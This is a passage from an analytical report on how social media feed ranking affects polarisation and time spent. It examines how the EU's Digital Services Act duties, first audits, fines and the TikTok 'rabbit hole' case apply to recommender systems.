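### Why the results differ

The papers don't report polarisation in identical units, but the thermometer and standard deviations bring them fairly close together.

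| Study | Change to the feed | Time before the last survey | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | 3 months | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | 7 days | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts added | 7 days | Other party 2.5 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on or off | 7 weeks | 0.00 standard deviations, combined with partisanship |
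| Stray and colleagues | Five prosocial rankings | 3–4 months | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller, index down 0.03 standard deviations |

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees from the earlier experiment on X, but the 2.1 covers only warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 is the change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one. Roughly half of that change seems to come from people cooling towards their own party, so on warmth towards the other party, the prosocial rankings probably had less than half the effect found in the earlier experiment.

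One likely reason is that the two studies could change different amounts of what people read. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people with political feeds and told them to use X daily in a browser, where they spent an average of 44 minutes a day. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge averaged about eight and a half minutes a day in the browser across all three sites, and the extension couldn't change what they read on their phones.

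The results also depend on which posts the change affects. Moving hostile posts down reduces exposure to one kind of content that there is good reason to think polarises people. A chronological feed shows fewer uncivil posts but more political and untrustworthy ones, so its effects may partly cancel out.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the difference between switching the ranking on and switching it off explains why Meta's experiment showed no effect, because its participants had already used a ranked feed for years and still followed the accounts they had found there. This could well be true of opinions on policy, but it doesn't explain the result on affective polarisation, which didn't change on X even when the researchers switched the ranking on.

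Some of the disagreement may also be only apparent. The probabilities Gauthier and colleagues report imply a margin of error of roughly 0.035 standard deviations for the effect of switching the ranking on. An effect as small as the 0.027 found in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would fall within that margin, so one study can find no effect and the other a tiny one without contradiction.

### What it would cost a company

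A platform is more likely to adopt a less divisive ranking if people keep using the site as much as before. The table shows how each prosocial ranking changed the minutes participants spent per day. The averages were about 5.5 minutes on Facebook, 3.0 on X and 1.8 on Reddit.

| Ranking | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
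| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

The paper reports its headline figures, −0.37 minutes for Facebook, +0.32 for X and −0.20 for Reddit, as averages over all five rankings. But they are almost identical to its separate results for the two bridging rankings. A simple average of the five would be −0.29, +0.13 and −0.12, so the headline figure for X probably overstates the gain.

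X would have had little commercial reason to reject the Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking, which raised time on the site by about 16% while reducing polarisation. Facebook faces a harder choice, because four of the five rankings reduced the time people spent there by between 5% and 8%, and the one that didn't, Diverse Approval, had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. These losses are still well below the 20% drop on Facebook with a chronological feed. Nobody knows why time spent rose on X and fell on Facebook.

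Companies measure engagement as well as time spent, and one that looked only at engagement would have judged Challenging Stereotypes a success. It raised the number of likes, shares and similar actions across the three sites by about 11%, although people said their experience had got worse.

The evidence from the earlier experiment on X is less favourable. The 2024 version of the paper reported no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. But ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which describe the published version, report that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts. According to ScienceBlog, they reacted at a slightly higher rate to the posts they saw.

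The commercial cost of a less hostile feed looks small, though it may vary by platform. Without waiting for the large companies to decide, members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let Bluesky users choose such feeds.

### Effects that these experiments miss

All four experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people scattered across networks with many millions of users, but didn't directly change their friends' feeds. If a less hostile feed makes people share fewer hostile posts, their friends benefit too. The experiments don't measure that benefit, and if any of those friends were in the comparison group, it would make the measured effect too small.

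People who write posts had no reason to change either, because a politician won't notice that attacks reach slightly fewer of 9,386 volunteers. If a whole platform ranked constructive posts higher, politicians and journalists might write more of them. Stray and colleagues expect both effects to make a real launch more powerful than their test. That is plausible but untested. Writers could also learn to imitate wording that the classifier scores highly without becoming less divisive.

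A company could study this by changing the feed for whole communities or regions and comparing them with others. The results would be less precise than if it assigned feeds to individual users, because a study of forty million people in forty regions has an effective sample size closer to forty.

The four studies also did not measure long-term effects. The longest gap between a changed feed and a final survey was about four months, while many people have used ranked feeds for over a decade. The accounts that people followed on X suggest that some effects build up, because each new account keeps supplying posts. None of the studies tested ranking by stated preference, so its long-term effects are also unknown.

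Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a feed lowers the well-being of 2% of its users by a full standard deviation and does nothing to the rest, the average falls by 0.02 standard deviations. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the standard error for well-being was 0.019, so a drop this small would look the same as no effect. The people most at risk may not even be in the sample, since these studies recruited adults, and two of them needed volunteers who used social media in a desktop browser.

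Finding harm to a particular group requires recruiting enough of its members, such as people recovering from an eating disorder, and measuring the outcome that matters to them. Since it would be unethical to show participants more of the material that may hurt them, researchers can randomly assign some to see less of it, and stop the experiment early if the benefit is clear.

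## Showing that a platform meets its legal duties

No law required the field experiments described above, but the DSA obliges the largest platforms in the EU to explain how their feeds work, look for harm their systems may cause and pay for an outside audit every year. The strictest rules apply to services that at least 10% of the EU's population visits each month, once the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated them. The Commission designated Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Smaller platforms have fewer duties, and national authorities supervise them.

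So far, companies and their auditors have relied mostly on documents, such as policies and risk reports, and much less on tests of what the recommender did.

### Describing the ranking (Article 27)

Article 27 requires a platform to set out the "main parameters" of its recommender in "plain and intelligible language". These include the most significant criteria for choosing what to show and the reasons for their relative importance. If the platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them at any time, with a control that is "directly and easily accessible".

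A platform could satisfy this wording and still tell people very little. Suppose X wrote that its feed favours posts users are likely to engage with, and that a reply counts for more than a like because it shows stronger interest. This description would have been true in 2023, when a reply weighed 54 times as much as a like, and would still be true now that a reply weighs ten times as much. A dated list of the weights would be better evidence, along with a test in which an auditor changes one weight and checks that the ranking of posts changes as the description implies.

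The DSA doesn't define its key terms, so some platforms wrote their own definitions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares the definitions in the first audits. TikTok took "main parameters" to mean "broad categories of signals", while the audits of YouTube and X included no definition. Pinterest considered its choice of feed easily accessible because a pop-up first offered the choice and users could later reach it in two clicks. Snap defined "easily accessible" as "available to all users", so a control ten menus deep could qualify. Snap also defined "directly" as visible and discoverable, but neither definition includes a number of clicks or a share of users who must be able to find the control.

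Platforms routinely test their designs on users, so they could supply this evidence. A company might ask 200 people to switch feeds, then report how many succeeded within a minute.

### Offering a feed without profiling (Article 38)

The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Auditors can test this with two sock-puppet accounts, using one to watch football videos and the other to watch cooking videos. Once the auditors turn profiling off on both, the two feeds should differ no more than those of two accounts with identical histories. The accounts need the same location, because TikTok's auditor found that TikTok's version without profiling uses location. The auditors should then close and reopen the app to check that profiling is still off.

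Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feed easier to reach and to keep a Dutch user's choice until the user changed it. The court set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal and argued that the Commission, not national courts, should handle such questions. Peers points out that the case law has not settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA against large platforms.

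The evidence in this case was unusually simple because anyone with a phone could repeat the test without knowing how Meta's model worked.

### Assessing and reducing risks (Articles 34 and 35)

Article 34 requires the largest platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks from their services at least once a year. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and people's mental well-being. Platforms must consider how the design of their recommenders affects each risk. Article 35 then requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks.

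*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok handled one of these risks in its 2025 report. TikTok accepted that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeatedly watching similar videos may harm their well-being even if every video follows the rules. But it grouped this risk with others, such as dangerous challenges, in a broad category. It rated the category as a whole "medium-high" for severity, "likely" for probability, and "medium" for the risk that remained after its safeguards. These ratings don't show how often the feed follows one sad video with another, or how much that contributes to the overall risk.

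TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which are supposed to avoid recommending a run of similar videos on sensitive themes. To support its rating of the remaining risk, TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion deals with videos TikTok permits, so removals are not evidence that it works. TikTok also reported how many people used its controls, but not whether the controls changed what those people saw.

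A comparison between users with and without dispersion would be much better evidence. In an invented example, 12% of teenagers who have just watched three videos about sadness get at least ten more in their next 50 if there is no dispersion, compared with 3% if there is. Dispersion has cut the share by three-quarters. But if a million teenagers are in this position, 30,000 still get that many even with dispersion, and TikTok would have to explain why it considers that acceptable.

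TikTok seems to have had the means to make such a comparison. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, of a control group of about 10% of users. TikTok had withheld from them design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case can't show whether the changes would have made a difference to him, but it is a strong reason for companies to keep such groups small, monitor them closely and end the comparison as soon as a benefit is clear.

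### Independent audits and data for researchers (Articles 37 and 40)

Article 37 requires each of these platforms to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess its compliance. The auditor must have the expertise to audit algorithms, and the platform must give it all relevant data. If an opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend changes. The platform publishes the audit and a separate report on what it did about the recommendations.

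A published audit proves that an audit took place, but to show that the auditor assessed compliance, it should also state how the auditor interpreted each duty, what tests they ran, how large the samples were and what results would have counted as failure. The Commission's detailed rules require less. They say that evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but set no thresholds, as Solarova and colleagues explain.

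Article 40 lets researchers request access to information that is already public on the platform, and lets approved researchers apply for internal data to study systemic risks. A platform could show that it complies by publishing how many requests it received, how long it took to answer them and why it refused any. The records it provides also need to be complete. If researchers get this data, they can help check whether the platform meets its other duties. For example, they could measure whether dispersion reduces runs of sad videos, instead of relying on TikTok's rating.

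### How the first auditors worked

Nineteen services published their first audits at the end of 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, carried out 17 of them. Auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking claims other than past financial results. It provides for five ways of gathering evidence, applied here to a setting that turns profiling off:

| Technique | Example |
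|---|---|
| Inspection | Read the company's policy and a sample of its code |
| Observation | Watch an employee use the setting |
| Inquiry | Ask managers how it works |
| Confirmation | Get supporting evidence from a third party |
| Re-performance | Use the setting on a test account and compare the feeds |

Solarova and colleagues argue that these techniques suit systems that rarely change. A company that requires two signatures on a payment today will probably require them tomorrow, but a feed learns from its users every day, so a check on one afternoon is weaker evidence of how it will behave next month. They also found that the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok were very inconsistent with each other and had little technical depth. They recommend adding behavioural tests with simulated users. ISAE 3000 already allows some of this, because an auditor who repeats a procedure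 on a test account is running a simple behavioural test.

EY tested YouTube by comparing recommendations before and after changing the user's options, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. For Facebook, EY used a weaker test, reviewing documentation and a sample change to a recommender. It concluded that the controls were easy to reach, but didn't describe how it had decided this. KPMG found that TikTok's options did change its recommender, but for another part of Article 27 it asked TikTok to compare its settings with its own internal benchmarks.

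The auditors also let the platforms interpret the law. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel quotes EY's contract with Meta, under which EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel objects that an auditor who works this way tests whether Meta follows its own interpretation of the DSA. For example, Meta defined "frequently" posting clearly illegal content on Facebook as at least seven violations in a year, with penalties starting at a 24-hour block in the region concerned.

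Letting platforms write the first definitions has some advantages. The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers some variation natural in a new system, and Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid standards might not suit every platform. Publishing the definitions also lets critics challenge them, as Holznagel does with the seven violations. These are reasons for auditors to publish a platform's definition and then judge it, which EY didn't do for Facebook. EY also didn't mention that Facebook's feed without profiling failed to stay on, which was the fault at issue in the Dutch case.

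Recommenders got the least scrutiny. In its YouTube audit, EY said it gave no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn included similar statements. EY's reason was that algorithms may not always work as intended and can contain their programmers' biases. Holznagel replies that these are reasons to test them. The Commission's rules require auditors to test algorithms only if they have "reasonable doubts", but Holznagel thinks years of research, journalism and whistleblowing should have been enough to raise them.

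### Withheld opinions and X's change of auditor

Auditors also declined to judge many duties that the Commission was already investigating. EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert counts four services that got no opinion on their main risk duties: AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

The auditors explained that the Commission might hold important evidence they hadn't seen. The European Contact Group, an industry group to which all three large firms belong, had advised its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Albert suspects the auditors also worried about their liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. Holznagel finds no exception for ongoing investigations in Article 37, and notes that EY described Facebook as fully cooperative, so EY didn't lack access.

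The auditors' argument would apply to any audit, because someone else might always hold evidence that the auditor lacks. An auditor can deal with this by stating what its opinion is based on. Declining to give an opinion also removes the independent check from the duties where a breach is most likely.

FTI Consulting, which audited X, did give opinions on duties under investigation, and was the only first-round auditor to issue negative opinions on Articles 34 and 35. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from data but did not produce it. X also had a policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for treating this policy only as a way to reduce risk, when leaving the posts up could also create risk.

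FTI's audit also had weaknesses. FTI cut back its planned tests of X's recommender because the experts it needed weren't available. The audit's negative opinions mostly describe gaps in X's risk assessment and don't measure harm to users.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on the risk duties. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then switched to BDO for the second round of audits, published in November 2025. BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, gave no conclusion on matters where the Commission was investigating X. Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

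Albert infers that X wanted an auditor it could expect to stay silent. The timing fits this motive but doesn't prove it, and some other EU rules require companies to change auditors regularly. Whatever the reason, X went from a negative opinion to none without having to show it had fixed anything. The DSA could prevent this if the Commission required new auditors to follow up on all of the previous auditor's negative findings.

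*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third round of reports on 1 December 2026, before all of them had appeared. Most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. This gives auditors a benchmark that the platforms didn't write, at least for minors. Meta states that it has "fully integrated" the guidelines, but auditors still need to test that claim.

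FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub refuses to check ages across its whole site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected that argument. An auditor can therefore give a negative opinion and keep its client, but Pornhub hasn't changed its policy in response.

### Fines and preliminary findings

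The Commission can request information from a company, open an investigation and then send preliminary findings, which are accusations that the company can answer. In a final decision, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to change the service. The company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments.

These are the main cases that concern social media design or transparency:

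| Date | Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Transparency | €120 million fine, which X is challenging in court |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | TikTok | Safety of minors' accounts | Preliminary finding |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Rabbit holes in the "For You" feed | Preliminary finding |

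The fine on X was the first under the DSA. The Commission objected to blue checkmarks that could mislead users about who was behind an account, to X's advertising archive, and to its restrictions on researchers' access to public data. The fine did not concern ranking. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). When it imposed the fine, the Commission was still investigating X's risk duties, the subject of FTI's negative opinions.

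In the February case against TikTok, the European Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It also considered TikTok's time limits too easy to dismiss. The Commission wants TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

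The July finding against Meta is similar. The Commission wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default on Facebook and Instagram (Chan, 2026, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle design features it calls addictive*). Meta replied that the Commission had ignored its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit it to 15 minutes a day. The Commission answered that parental controls take time and technical skill that many parents lack. Meta could strengthen its case by showing how much less time teenagers with these accounts spend on Instagram than similar teenagers without them.

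The other July finding against TikTok also involves the recommender. TikTok lets 16- and 17-year-olds make their accounts public, and the "For You" feed can then recommend their videos to any user (IDPC, *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026).

### The case against TikTok's "For You" feed

Officials told reporters that the November finding was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking. It concerns videos, such as "what I eat in a day", that are legal and follow TikTok's rules but may do harm when someone sees hundreds of them.

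The Commission used TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. One official said the investigators "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". If so, the difficulty of understanding a recommender's code is a weak reason for auditors to give no opinion on what the recommender does.

According to the Commission, TikTok's dispersion doesn't work, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and "Not interested" stops working after a while. The last claim partly fits the clone experiments described earlier, in which later viewing could bring back a rejected topic. It therefore matters a lot whether the Commission's test accounts kept watching the unwanted videos, but outsiders can't check because the Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. TikTok, however,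 can see the evidence and challenge it.

Chan (2026) reported in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls more accessible. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that users already have "direct and intuitive control".

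These remedies would change what the ranking optimises, but they wouldn't necessarily end rabbit holes. Someone with an eating disorder may ask for dieting videos, and a feed that followed the request would supply them. Many people also watch without liking videos or changing settings, and few answer surveys, so TikTok would know less about what they want. TikTok would still need to limit repetition of topics that become harmful in large amounts.

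### China and the United States

China regulates recommenders more directly. Since March 2022, its rules on recommendation algorithms have required companies to let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that describe their interests. The rules also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and some companies have to register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. But the rules also require companies to promote "mainstream" values. A company could comply by favouring what the government wants people to see, which is a different aim from giving users good reason to rely on the ranking.

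Some US states instead regulate the feeds that minors get by default. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict feeds ranked with data about a young user unless a parent agrees. A platform can still show posts from accounts the user follows. To show that it complies, a platform would need evidence that it identifies minors correctly, and would then need to pass much the same test as for Article 38. These laws have a big advantage over Article 38 because they don't depend on teenagers finding a setting. However, the Facebook and Instagram experiment found that adults with chronological feeds saw more political and untrustworthy content, so a chronological feed isn't automatically safer. NetChoice, an industry group, has challenged California's law on free speech grounds.

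States also settle with individual companies. EU officials said TikTok's recent settlement with Alabama "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

### Whether disclosure changes the ranking

There is little evidence that disclosure duties have changed what feeds optimise. A company can accurately describe a ranking that puts angry political posts first, and Article 27 doesn't require the company to change it. Twitter halved the weight its ranking gave to replies soon after publishing that weight in 2023, and X has since cut it further. Publicity may have contributed, but the company could have had many other reasons.

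Describing a risk every year doesn't guarantee action either. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that Meta's first four annual reports had identified this risk and that it had remained largely unchanged. The case is about advertising, but TikTok's report on similar videos also acknowledged a risk and gave weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

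Holznagel calls Articles 27 and 38 "nice to have" and sees Articles 34 and 35 as the ones that could limit harm from recommenders. That seems right, since only the risk duties in Articles 34 and 35 require a platform to change a harmful ranking, even one it has described honestly and few users have switched off. Disclosure still helps indirectly, because critics can use published weights and risk reports to find problems, and the Commission used TikTok's own risk assessments against it. But the Commission must prove its case before it can use the risk duties to force a platform to change its ranking, and no final decision has yet required a platform to stop ranking by engagement.

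The Commission has also proposed a more direct rule in its KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" could make this rule easy to evade. With Twitter's revised 2023 weights, a predicted survey answer needed a weight of about 2.0 before the useful explainer outranked the angry post. A company could give the survey answer a weight of 0.01 and truthfully say it no longer relied solely on engagement, even though the angry post still ranked first.

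A rule about results would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. It might state that a child who has watched three videos about extreme dieting should be shown no more than two more among the next 50 videos. Regulators would then have to define extreme dieting carefully, or platforms might also hide videos that help people recover from an eating disorder.
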